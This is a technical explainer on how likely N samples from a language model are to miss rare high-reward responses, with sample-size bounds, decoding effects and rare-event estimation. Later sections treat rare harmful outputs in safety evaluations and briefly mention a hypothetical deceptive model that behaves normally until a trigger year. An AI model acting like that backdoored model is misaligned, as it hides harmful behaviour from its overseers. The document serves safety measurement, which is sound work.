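# Support coverage: the chance that rare high-reward outputs never appear among N reference samples

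## Reference samples, rewards and the near-optimal set

Support coverage is about whether a batch of N answers from a language model to the same prompt contains a good one. Many methods for improving a model start with such a batch, score the answers with a program or a second model, and then either return the best answer or train the model on the scored batch. Scoring can only rank the answers already in the batch, and if good answers are rare, a batch of ordinary size may contain none.

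A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one of them, and the process repeats with the longer text until the model emits an end marker or hits a length limit. The starting text is the prompt, x. The text that follows is the response, y, and H stands for its length in tokens. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write the probability of a whole text as a product over its tokens. For a response to a prompt this gives

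π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_{H−1}).

In reinforcement learning, π denotes a policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a map from each prompt to a probability distribution over complete responses. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model that supplies the N samples, and it stays fixed during sampling. It is usually the model from before the training in question.

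A reward r(x, y) is a number that measures how good a response is. In mathematics and programming, it often comes from a verifier, an automatic check with a definite result. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) used counting problems, each with a single integer answer. Its verifier looks for the last integer on the answer line, falls back on integers elsewhere in the response, and gives 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. A response that reaches the limit of 4,352 tokens scores 0 whatever it contains. For tasks without such a check, developers train a reward model on human comparisons between responses, and the reward can take many values.

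### Three uses of a batch

Best-of-N is the simplest use of reference samples. The system draws N responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. Huang and colleagues point out that if the rewards are accurate, this fails to return an optimal response only when none of the N is optimal. Best-of-N doesn't train the model, so the next prompt requires another N samples.

The second use is fine-tuning on a stored batch. Developers draw N responses to each training prompt once, score them, and store each with a weight w(x, y). They then train the model to minimise the average of −w(x, y) log π(y | x), which makes the stored responses more probable in proportion to their weights. They can reuse the same data many times. This is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning when correct responses have a weight of 1 and the rest have 0. Chaudhry drew 192 responses to each of 100 problems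 of mixed difficulty and used 7,961 of the 19,200 responses for training. Only 595 of those came from the 34 hardest problems, and five problems contributed nothing because none of their 192 responses was correct.

Reinforcement learning draws new batches of responses throughout training. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for language models, the current model writes a small group of responses to each prompt. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average, adjusts the model and samples again. Chaudhry's GRPO runs used the same 19,200 responses over 300 steps, each with eight prompts and eight responses per prompt. A group whose rewards are all equal produces no adjustment, so the model learns nothing from a prompt when all eight answers are wrong. Only the first batch comes from the starting model. As Huang and colleagues stress, the chance of finding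 a good response in later batches depends on the model as it changes.

### The KL-regularised objective and its optimum

A model that pursues reward alone can drift far from its starting point and exploit errors in the reward. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. For a single prompt the objective becomes

J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E_π means the average over responses drawn from π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over those same responses of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies agree. A response that the new policy makes a thousand times more probable contributes log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If the new policy gives any probability to a response that the reference policy can never produce, the divergence is infinite.

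The coefficient β sets how much each nat of divergence counts against reward. At β = 0.1, ten nats of divergence cancel out one unit of reward. A smaller β reduces the penalty, so the policy can move further from the reference to increase reward.

One policy maximises this objective:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over responses from the reference policy, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, call π* the Boltzmann target. Substituting the definition of π* into the objective gives J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when π = π*, so π* maximizes J.

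The running example is one prompt with a binary verifier, where the reference policy gives a correct response with probability p = 0.001 and β = 0.1. A correct response has reward 1, so the formula multiplies its probability by exp(10), about 22,026, before dividing by Z. An incorrect response has reward 0, so its factor is 1. The normaliser Z is therefore 0.999 + 0.001 × 22,026, or about 23.0. Under the target, which is the regularised optimum, the probability of a correct response is 22.0/23.0, or 95.7 percent.

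This result is sensitive to β. The target would be correct 0.27 percent of the time at β = 1, about 13 percent at β = 0.2, and all but two times in a million at β = 0.05. The optimum at β = 0.1 is not always correct either. A policy that spread all its probability over correct responses, in the reference policy's proportions, would get a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.1 × 6.91, for a total of 0.309. The Boltzmann target gets a reward of only 0.957, but its penalty is smaller, at 0.643, so its total is slightly higher, at 0.314.

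The target policy also determines the weights for fine-tuning on a stored batch. Shu and colleagues prove that if the samples come from π_ref, weighting each one by exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x) makes π* the target of the fine-tuning loss. In the running example, the weight is about 957 for a correct response and 0.043 for an incorrect one. Fine-tuning on only the correct responses targets a different policy, one that is always correct. Nobody knows Z(x) exactly, so their method estimates it from the same N samples.

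Real training runs differ from this description in some ways. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on one of its models, reports that a weak penalty or none at all can work better in mathematics, and Chaudhry's GRPO runs set it to zero. DeepSeek's objective also distinguishes the earlier policy that generated the current batch from the earlier policy that anchors the penalty, and these may be different models. Notation varies too. Liu and colleagues write τ for β, and Huang and colleagues write 1/η. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the penalty by 1/β, so a large β in that paper corresponds to a small β here.

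### The near-optimal set

With a binary verifier it is obvious which responses count as good. Other rewards need a tolerance. For some γ ≥ 0, the near-optimal set of a prompt is

A_γ(x) = {y : r(x, y) ≥ max r − γ},

where the maximum runs over all possible responses to x, including those that nobody has sampled. The reference probability p is the total probability that π_ref gives to this set. With a 0/1 verifier, any γ below 1 makes A_γ the set of correct responses, provided there are some. If the verifier rejects everything, the maximum is 0, every response belongs to the set and p equals 1, so the definition is informative only for prompts that have a solution.

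Suppose instead that the reward for a program is the share of unit tests it passes. Say 0.1 percent of the reference policy's programs pass every test, another 2 percent pass at least nine tenths, and another 30 percent pass at least half. Then p is 0.001 at γ = 0, 0.021 at γ = 0.1 and 0.321 at γ = 0.5. A larger tolerance γ can never lower p, but it may let in programs that fail half their tests, so p is hard to interpret without its γ.

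The set matters because the probability of any one response is almost always negligible. Wu and colleagues tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics benchmarks and measured an average uncertainty of 0.44 nats per token and an average response length of 10,422 tokens. Multiplying these gives about 4,600 nats, or a probability of about one in 10^2,000 for a typical response. This estimate is rough because it multiplies two averages, but a better one would still leave such a response very unlikely to appear twice. The same model answered correctly 54.5 percent of the time. That probability was spread over an enormous number of different texts that end in the right answer, and p is the sum of their probabilities. The improbability of one particular proof or program is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to sample a correct one.

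The verifier determines which responses belong to the near-optimal set, so even small formatting rules can change the set. When Wu and colleagues tested base models on a collection of puzzles, the automatic check often expected a different format from the one the models used. The models wrote fractions in typesetting code, left out spaces between digits or wrapped structured answers in extra markup. The researchers extended the answer extraction to accept these forms. Such a change raises p without changing the model. Chaudhry's verifier checks only the final number, so its near-optimal set includes responses that reach the right integer by faulty reasoning.

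### How decoding settings change p

Decoding settings can change the model's probabilities before sampling, so p must refer to the distribution that actually produces the samples. Wu and colleagues therefore define a question's success probability under the full decoding protocol.

The model first computes a raw score for each token, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum. Temperature, T, divides the scores before that step. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, write the effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and renormalising. Values below 1 favour the likeliest tokens and values above 1 flatten the distribution. (Some authors also call β a temperature, but β belongs to the training objective and T to the sampler.)

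Truncation discards the unlikely tokens and renormalises the rest. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold, and min-p keeps tokens whose probability is above a fixed fraction of the largest.

An invented example shows how these settings affect p. Suppose the first token determines which method the model uses, and the three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. The third method always leads to the right answer, and the other two never do.

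| Setting | p if only the third method works | p if only the first works |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no truncation | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| T = 0.7 | 0.011 | 0.97 |
| T = 1.3 | 0.075 | 0.82 |
| T = 1, top-p 0.95 | 0 | 0.94 |

Top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps only the first two tokens, whose probabilities sum to 0.96, so the third can never be sampled. Whether a setting helps depends on how highly the model ranks the good responses.

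For many ordinary questions, the high-reward outputs are among the model's most probable ones, and truncation keeps them. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question. Accuracy under sampling is the average over questions of p, the chance that one sampled response is correct. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 lowered accuracy by 17 to 38 percentage points in six of the models, mostly because responses ran to the length limit or never stated an answer. The other seven lost at most 10 points. For the six, the best truncation setting brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7. Truncation can therefore raise p on average even if it sets p to zero for a prompt whose high-reward outputs it excludes.

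Truncation gives some tokens zero probability, which temperature alone never does. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) derives top-k as a softmax over the k best tokens, with a probability of exactly zero for all others. Under truncation, the probability of a response is still the product of its token probabilities, as in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026), so a response with even one excluded token has probability zero.

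Such exclusions are common in human writing. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that top-p at 0.95 excludes about 4 percent of the tokens that human writers chose, and top-k at 50 about 8 percent. If exclusions were independent, fewer than 2 in 100 human passages of 100 tokens would have every token allowed by the top-p setting. The researchers caution that exclusions can depend on one another, so this is only an indication. It also applies to individual passages, whereas p is zero only if every member of the near-optimal set contains an excluded token. That is plausible when the solution needs one unusual step, but much less so when it can be phrased in many ways.

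Training recipes differ on whether to accept this risk. DeepSeek truncates during sampling to keep very unlikely tokens out of the training data, then excludes the same tokens from the model being trained so that both policies choose from the same set. *Stale but Stable* (2026) turns truncation off and samples at temperature 1 from the full vocabulary. ROLL, a training framework in a survey by Wang and colleagues, truncates severely, sampling at temperature 0.95 with top-p 0.7 and top-k 50. Two projects that start from the same model can therefore have different values of p for the same prompt.

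### Nominal and stored support

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with probability above zero. For a language model, this is the nominal support. Without truncation, it includes every finite response that fits within the length limit because, as Wu and colleagues note, the softmax gives every token some probability, since the exponential of a finite score is always positive. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gives positive probability to a correct proof of any theorem whose proof fits in its window, though nobody expects to see such a proof in practice.

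Stored support is the set of responses that appear among the N samples, so it has at most N members, whereas a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000 different responses of 1,000 tokens. When writers in this field call a good response "absent" or "outside the support", they usually mean that it did not appear in the sample. The model could have produced it, and a later model may produce it often with no change in nominal support. An absent response is impossible only if truncation or some other hard restriction on the output rules it out.

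Developers often treat the two kinds of absence alike. When DeepSeek built a set of synthetic tasks for reinforcement learning, it kept only those with a non-zero pass@100, meaning at least one of 100 attempts succeeded. This rule removes impossible tasks, but it would also remove most tasks like the running example, where a success comes once in a thousand attempts. The correct responses in that example are in the nominal support because p is above zero. The probability that a batch of N samples misses them all, leaving none in the stored support, is 0.999^N.

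## The chance of missing the set and the number of samples needed

Each response from the reference policy falls outside the near-optimal set with probability 1 − p. If the N samples are independent, these probabilities multiply, so the miss probability, the chance that the whole batch falls outside the set, is (1 − p)^N. In the running example, where p = 0.001, a GRPO group of eight responses has no correct answer 99.2 percent of the time. A batch of 192, the number Chaudhry drew for each problem, has none 82.5 percent of the time. A batch of 1,000 contains one correct response on average, but some batches have two or three, and 36.8 percent have none.

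If δ is the highest miss probability a developer will accept, the borderline case is (1 − p)^N = δ. Solving for N gives the minimum batch size, and solving for p gives an upper bound on p, at confidence 1 − δ, when a batch contains no successes.

### Solving for the number of samples

Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^N ≤ δ gives N log(1 − p) ≤ log δ. Both logarithms are negative, so dividing by log(1 − p) reverses the inequality:

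N ≥ log(1/δ) / (−log(1 − p)).

For p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05 the numerator is 2.9957 and the denominator 0.0010005. The quotient is 2,994.2, so a 95 percent chance of at least one correct response takes 2,995 samples.

The exact expression lies between two simpler ones. The quantity −log(1 − p) is at most p/(1 − p), because 1/(1 − p) equals 1 + p/(1 − p) and log(1 + u) is never more than u. Shu and colleagues use this to show that N must be at least ((1 − p)/p) log(1/δ). Since −log(1 − p) is also at least p, log(1/δ)/p samples are enough. The two bounds differ by log(1/δ) however small p is, which is about three samples at δ = 0.05. When p is small, log(1/δ)/p is accurate enough for practical purposes.

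| p | 50% chance of a hit | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 29 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 0.0001 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |
| 0.000001 | 693,147 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 6,907,752 |

The number of samples needed is more sensitive to p than to the accepted miss probability. Cutting the miss probability from 5 percent to 0.1 percent multiplies the batch size by 2.3, while a tenfold fall in p multiplies it by ten. These batch sizes are large enough to make at least one good response likely, but one may be too few for training because estimates that rest on a handful of heavily weighted samples have high variance.

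Developers usually want a hit on every prompt in a collection. With M prompts, the chance that at least one goes without is no more than the sum of the M separate miss probabilities (the union bound). Write p_min for the smallest reference probability in the collection. Each miss probability is at most (1 − p_min)^N, which is at most exp(−N p_min), so the sum is at most M exp(−N p_min). Keeping this below δ requires

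N ≥ log(M/δ) / p_min.

For 1,000 prompts as hard as the running example, and δ = 0.05, this gives 9,904 samples per prompt, or 9.9 million in all. With 2,995 samples per prompt, about 50 of the 1,000 prompts would have no correct response. The number of samples needed per prompt grows only logarithmically with the number of prompts, so each of 1,000 prompts needs 3.3 times as many samples as a single prompt would.

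The union bound holds even if the prompts' results depend on one another. It requires few unnecessary samples when the results are independent, since the exact requirement for 1,000 independent prompts is 9,874. It requires many more unnecessary samples when prompts differ in difficulty, because a single prompt with p = 10^-6 would raise the requirement to 9.9 million samples for every prompt, including the easy ones. Averages over prompts of unequal difficulty therefore need a different calculation.

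### Bounding p after a run of failures

Suppose that N samples contain no success. A large p would make that result unlikely. Ruling out every p for which N straight failures would have a probability below α leaves values up to

p_upper = 1 − α^(1/N).

At α = 0.05 this is a 95 percent upper confidence bound. Since log 20 is 2.996, the bound is very close to 3/N, an approximation called the rule of three. The 95 percent means that the procedure puts the bound below the true p at most one time in twenty. The probability that p lies below the bound in a particular case can differ from 95 percent, because it also depends on how plausible each value of p was beforehand.

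After 100 straight failures, the 95 percent upper bound on p is 2.95 percent. DeepSeek's rule of discarding tasks that the model fails 100 times in a row therefore has about a one in twenty chance of discarding a task that the model solves in 3 percent of attempts. After 8,192 failures the bound is about 3.66 × 10^-4, low enough to exclude the running example. But 8,192 straight failures would still occur 44 percent of the time for a prompt with p = 10^-4, and 92 percent of the time for one with p = 10^-5.

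To choose N, a developer needs a lower bound on p, because the number of samples needed rises as p falls. A run of failures provides only an upper bound, and the lower bound stays at zero however long the run is. After 8,192 failures, the first success may be one batch or a million batches away, and the developer can't tell which from the failures alone.

Sampling until the first success avoids having to choose N, but the number of draws needed varies widely. In the running example, one search in twenty succeeds within about 50 draws, and another one in twenty still has not succeeded after 2,994. The first success also gives only a rough estimate of p. With one success in 1,000 attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for p runs from 2.5 × 10^-5 to 5.6 × 10^-3, a factor of more than 200.

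Estimating p accurately takes more samples than finding one hit. The estimated success rate has a relative standard error of √((1 − p)/(Np)), so an error of 10 percent requires about 100/p samples, or 100,000 in the running example. For an event with a probability of 10^-9, this is 10^11 samples, which is the number *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives for brute-force sampling.

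### Clean tests and rare harmful outputs

The same arithmetic applies when p is the probability of a harmful response. A safety test with no failures gives the same upper bound on p as a search of the same size with no successes. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in which none of 2,800 responses showed the misbehaviour in question. The 95 percent upper bound from such a result is 0.107 percent, or about 1,070 cases in a million responses.

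*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the probability of a clean test followed by trouble. With N test samples and K responses after release, it is

(1 − p)^N × [1 − (1 − p)^K].

Suppose a test draws N = 2,800 samples, the release draws K = 1,000,000, and each sample fails with probability p. If p is 10^-4, there is a 76 percent chance that the test shows no failures and the release then produces at least one. At p = 10^-5, the chance is 97 percent. The release is likely to pass without a failure only when p is well below one in a million.

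Repeated sampling turns up harmful responses that a single answer can miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak (wording designed to defeat a model's safety training). They compared one answer per request, generated by always choosing the most likely token, with 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6 to 74.0 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.0 to 27.1 percent for Phi-4 and from 0.3 to 17.9 percent for Olmo-3-7B.

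Some of that rise may come from the automatic judge that labelled the answers. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63 percent of the requests, even if the model never misbehaved. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. The same problem affects searches for rare correct answers, because a verifier's false positives can outnumber the real successes when p is small enough.

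### When the samples are not independent

The formula fails when one random draw determines several samples, because those samples are not independent. Identical responses alone don't show that this has happened, since independent draws can coincide. If a faulty cache stores every response four times, 1,000 samples contain only 250 independent draws, and the miss probability in the running example rises from 37 to 78 percent. At temperature 0 the model gives the same response every time, apart from small numerical differences between runs, so N has no effect.

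Partial dependence is harder to notice. Suppose the model starts each response with a plan, chooses the right plan 1 percent of the time, and then succeeds with it 10 percent of the time. A wrong plan never works, so p is 0.001 as before. To save computation, a developer generates 10 plans and continues each 100 times. Each of the 1,000 responses still has a 0.001 chance of being correct, but the batch misses 90 percent of the time, because usually none of the 10 plans is right. With a single plan and 1,000 continuations, it would miss 99 percent of the time.

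Because (1 − p)^N is convex in p, when the samples in a batch share a condition that makes them all more or less likely to succeed, the average miss probability is at least as high as the one computed from the average p. Dependence can also lower the miss probability if it spreads the samples out. For example, if a developer divides the possible responses into N groups of equal probability and draws one response from each, the batch misses no more often than N independent samples would, and usually less often.

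The prompt's wording is one such shared condition, and it can have a very large effect. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer with probability 1.3 × 10^-7 to the original wording and 0.28 to one of the paraphrases. A thousand samples from the original wording would almost certainly include no harmful answer. If each sample used one of the 26 wordings at random, the average p would be at least about 0.011, and only about 2 in 100,000 batches of 1,000 samples would include no harmful answer. The estimate for the original wording is far too small to check with their direct counts of 10,000 samples, and the paraphrase is the most harmful of the 25. Still, the example shows that finding no harmful answers with one wording can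 imply little about another.

### How p depends on response length

Length affects the number of samples needed only through p, but that number can grow exponentially with length. Suppose a solution takes H tokens and the model gets each one right with probability s, given that all the earlier ones were right. If any wrong token makes the solution fail, p = s^H, and the rule of thumb for the batch size becomes log(1/δ)/s^H. At s = 0.99, a 95 percent chance of a hit takes 7 samples when H is 100, 455 when H is 500 and about 69,400 when H is 1,000.

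Small changes in reliability have just as large an effect. Raising s from 0.99 to 0.999 brings the requirement at H = 1,000 back down to 7 samples. The requirement is also 7 if the model makes mistakes at 1 percent of the steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of those mistakes.

Few tasks require every token to be right, so H is often the wrong exponent. A proof of 1,000 tokens may involve only ten decisions that matter, and the rest may allow many wordings. If the model makes each of those decisions correctly 90 percent of the time, p is about 0.35. Longer responses can even raise p, since they leave room to check the work, and a higher length limit lets the model finish solutions that would otherwise be cut off. The right exponent is the number of steps that must all go right with no chance of repair. Developers rarely know that number in advance, so they can't estimate p from length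 alone.

### Estimating probabilities below 1/N

Researchers can estimate the probability of outputs too rare to appear in a direct sample. Nearly all of this work concerns harmful or otherwise unwanted outputs, but the same mathematics applies to correct ones.

The usual method is importance sampling, which draws from a second distribution, the proposal, in which the event is common, and then corrects for the difference. Each sampled response y gets the weight π_ref(y | x)/q(y | x), where q is the proposal's probability, and the estimate of p is the sum of the successes' weights divided by N. Suppose a proposal for the running example makes every correct response 500 times as likely. It then succeeds half the time, and each success has a weight of 1/500. A thousand samples would estimate p with a relative standard error of about 3 percent, compared with 100 percent for direct sampling.

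Real proposals don't raise the probability of every correct response by the same factor. As Yang and colleagues point out, a response's weight is the product of its per-token ratios, so small discrepancies compound. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 tokens multiplies to nearly 14,000. A few responses can then dominate the estimate, and if the proposal very rarely produces some type of correct response, a typical batch will miss that type's contribution to p.

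#### Rare outputs over random prompts

Wu and Hilton (2024) studied an early version of the problem at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The prompt was random, the model always chose its most likely next token, and they tried to estimate how often that token would be a particular one. According to ARC, the prompts came from eight distributions, and the true probabilities lay between 10^-9 and 10^-5. The models had only one, two or four layers. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, so even the most frequent events would appear less than once on average in direct sampling.

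Importance sampling, which used the model's gradients to find prompts that made the target token more likely, did best in these tests. ARC was more interested in fitting a probability distribution to the model's internal activations and calculating the tail probability from that, without having to find an example. ARC supports this approach with the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) makes a related case for looking inside models, using the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

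Later work complicated ARC's ranking. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that searches over prompts often find no example of the rarest events and so estimate their probability as exactly zero. ARC's error measure is infinite for such estimates, so ARC first adjusted every method's output with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu devised a measure that can score estimates of zero, along with a new estimator that reaches the rare event through a series of less rare ones. Their estimator often did better when over- and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, ARC's activation method could beat it, because that method tends to overestimate. Overestimating p is the dangerous error when deciding how many samples to draw, because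 it leads to drawing too few.

#### Rare responses to a fixed prompt

The reference probability p concerns random responses to one prompt, and several methods from 2026 address this case. Angell and colleagues built their proposals by adding a vector to the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common. They tuned the vector's strength on a tenth of the requests. Their results with 1,000 samples per request generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000 samples, and they estimated the overall saving at a factor of 10 to 20.

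Logit path extrapolation uses a less safe variant of the model in another way. It mixes the two models' raw token scores, or logits, at every step:

mixed score = λ × (original model's score) + (1 − λ) × (variant's score).

At λ = 0 the model is the variant, which misbehaves often, and at λ = 1 it is the original. The method measures the rate of misbehaviour at values of λ where it is easy to observe. Below 50 percent, these rates fall roughly on a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and extending that line to λ = 1 gives an estimate of the original model's rate.

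The first test used Qwen 3 4B and a copy modified to remove its tendency to refuse. Of 200 harmful prompts, the test included only those on which the original model never complied in 100 attempts. These were divided by whether it complied at least once in 100,000. Logit path extrapolation separated the two groups as well as direct sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer responses. This test checks only whether the estimates rank prompts correctly, not whether they are close to the true probabilities. Extrapolation also beat importance sampling, but the importance sampling used the modified copy as its proposal, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used.

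One reader objected that the method can underestimate the failure rate when failures take more than one form. Suppose the original model calls its user a numbskull once in a million responses and a buffoon once in 100,000, while the variant says "numbskull" constantly and "buffoon" almost never. Mixing in the variant makes only the first insult common. Extrapolating the line back to the original model then gives a rate of about one in a million, but the true rate of insults is eleven times higher. The reader proposed capping how much the mixture can raise the probability of any token. If the mixture can at most double the probability of each token in a 20-token response, no event can become more than 2^20, or about a million, times likelier than in the original. Dividing the mixture's failure rate by 2^20 therefore gives a guaranteed lower bound on the original's. At 100 tokens the factor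 is about 10^30, which makes the bound too low to be useful unless the mixture raises probabilities substantially at only a few tokens. One of the method's developers replied that this was a way to choose proposals for importance sampling.

ALE, the method of Reichherzer and colleagues, provides some evidence on the objection. It builds on logit path extrapolation but needs only one batch of labelled samples. In their main example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write comparisons of secret codes that don't leak information through timing. The model fails when it writes an ordinary equality test, and 2,000 samples typically contain no failure. ALE reverses the change fine-tuning made to the token probabilities and exaggerates the reversal until failures are common. At one such setting, a batch of 1,024 samples contained 124 failures.

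The batch gives both a point on the line and its slope. The slope of the log failure rate is the average, over failing responses, of how fast each response's log-probability changes with the setting. The two models' token probabilities are enough to calculate this average, so labelled batches at other settings aren't needed.

Across 41 test cases with failure rates down to about 10^-5, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts. ALE mainly reduces the number of responses that need labels. For the 14 short-expression problems, it labelled about 14,000 responses but generated about 50,000, because it also needs unlabelled samples to find a suitable setting.

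Reichherzer and colleagues also tested longer functions that can fail in several ways. They measured the overlap, meaning the share of failures in the direct counts that also appeared, as the same program, in the amplified batch. In one case with no overlap, importance sampling on that batch gave 1.3 percent of the true rate, while extrapolation was 31 percent too high. In another, with 12 percent overlap, importance sampling gave 4 percent of the true rate and extrapolation gave 12 percent. So the objection describes a real problem, and it affects importance sampling more. In all seven cases with at least 90 percent overlap, importance sampling was closer to the true rate, and extrapolation was too high, once by a factor of five. Measuring the overlap requires the direct counts that the method is meant to replace.

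Yang and colleagues estimated the smallest probabilities. They trained the proposal by changing the model's weights to make the event more common, with a penalty that keeps the proposal close to the original model. They mainly tested whether a particular token appeared in a short text, because the model's token probabilities give accurate reference values for such events, down to 10^-9. For events rarer than 10^-7, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even after counting the compute used for training. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95 percent of estimates were within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the reference value. That is too imprecise for a common event, but a developer could still use it to judge whether a search needs thousands of samples or billions.

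Their training needs a smooth signal that points towards the event before it has ever happened. When the event is a particular token, the token's probability provides that signal. A hard mathematics problem has no obvious equivalent. The other methods need a model that already produces the event often. Safety researchers can make one by weakening a model's refusals, but for a rare correct solution they would need a model that already solves the problem, and anyone with that model could take the solution directly from it.

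## Coverage across many prompts

A model can have the same average success rate on two sets of prompts but miss far more prompts in one of them. It misses a prompt when none of its N samples is correct. Suppose every prompt in the first set has p = 0.1, while half the prompts in the second set have p = 0.199 and half have p = 0.001, as in the running example. With one sample per prompt, the model scores 10 percent on both sets. With N = 100, its chance of missing any given prompt in the first set is 0.9^100, or about 0.003 percent. In the second set, it misses the hard prompts 90.5 percent of the time and the easier ones almost never, so it misses about 45 percent of the set.

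As with samples that share a condition, differences in p between prompts can only raise the average miss probability above what the average p would give. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that spreading p out further without changing its average can only widen this gap. Calculating pass@k from average accuracy would overestimate it, so *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) lets accuracy vary from question to question.

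### Response coverage

Huang and colleagues summarise a set of prompts by its response coverage, C, the average of 1/p. For a single prompt, 1/p is the expected number of draws up to and including the first good response, so a smaller C is better. C is 10 for the even set. For the split set it is (5.03 + 1,000)/2, or about 503, and nearly all of that comes from the hard half.

Response coverage gives a bound on the average miss probability:

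E[(1 − p)^N] ≤ C/N.

The proof needs only Markov's inequality, under which a non-negative quantity with average m is at least t with probability at most m/t. A batch of N samples misses every good response exactly when the first one would come after draw N. The first good response takes 1/p draws on average, so the miss probability for one prompt is at most 1/(pN). Averaging over prompts gives the bound C/N.

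| N | Even set: average miss | Even set: C/N | Split set: average miss | Split set: C/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.003% | 10% | 45% | 503% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 1% | 18.4% | 50% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.1% | 0.002% | 5% |

The bound is loose for the even set and useless for the split set at N = 100, where it exceeds 100 percent. It can easily be tightened somewhat. The miss probability is at most exp(−Np), and u exp(−u) is at most 1/e, so the average miss probability is at most C/(eN). For the split set at N = 1,000, this gives 18.5 percent, almost exactly the true value. No bound of this form can be much tighter without more information about how p varies.

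C/ε samples per prompt are enough to keep the average miss probability below ε. For the split set at ε = 0.05, this comes to about 10,050 samples per prompt, although 2,302 would be enough.

A single prompt with p = 0 makes C infinite. If one prompt in 1,000 is impossible and the rest have p = 0.1, the bound is useless at every N, yet the impossible prompt adds only 0.1 percentage points to the average miss probability. If that prompt instead has p = 10^-9, C is finite but still about a million. The remedy is to set aside a small share of the hardest prompts, count them all as missed, and apply the bound to the rest. The result then depends on a likelihood quantile, the value of p that all but the chosen share of prompts exceed.

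Average reward is also a poor indicator of C during training. Huang and colleagues show that reward can rise while response coverage becomes exponentially worse. They call this coverage collapse.

### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a measure that an impossible prompt can't ruin. It compares the reference policy with a second policy, π_c, that does the task well. The coverage profile is

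Cov_N = the probability that π_c(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ≥ N,

where x is a random prompt and y is a response from the comparison policy π_c. It measures how often a good policy writes something that the reference policy makes at least N times less likely. Smaller is again better.

Cov_N can be written in terms of p if the comparison policy π_c is the reference policy restricted to the near-optimal set, with its probabilities divided by p so that they sum to one. Every response from this policy has a ratio of 1/p, so Cov_N is the share of prompts with p ≤ 1/N. For the split set, this share is one half for every N from 6 to 1,000 and zero above that. If some other comparison policy can solve a prompt for which p = 0, the ratio is infinite there, but the prompt still adds at most its own share to Cov_N.

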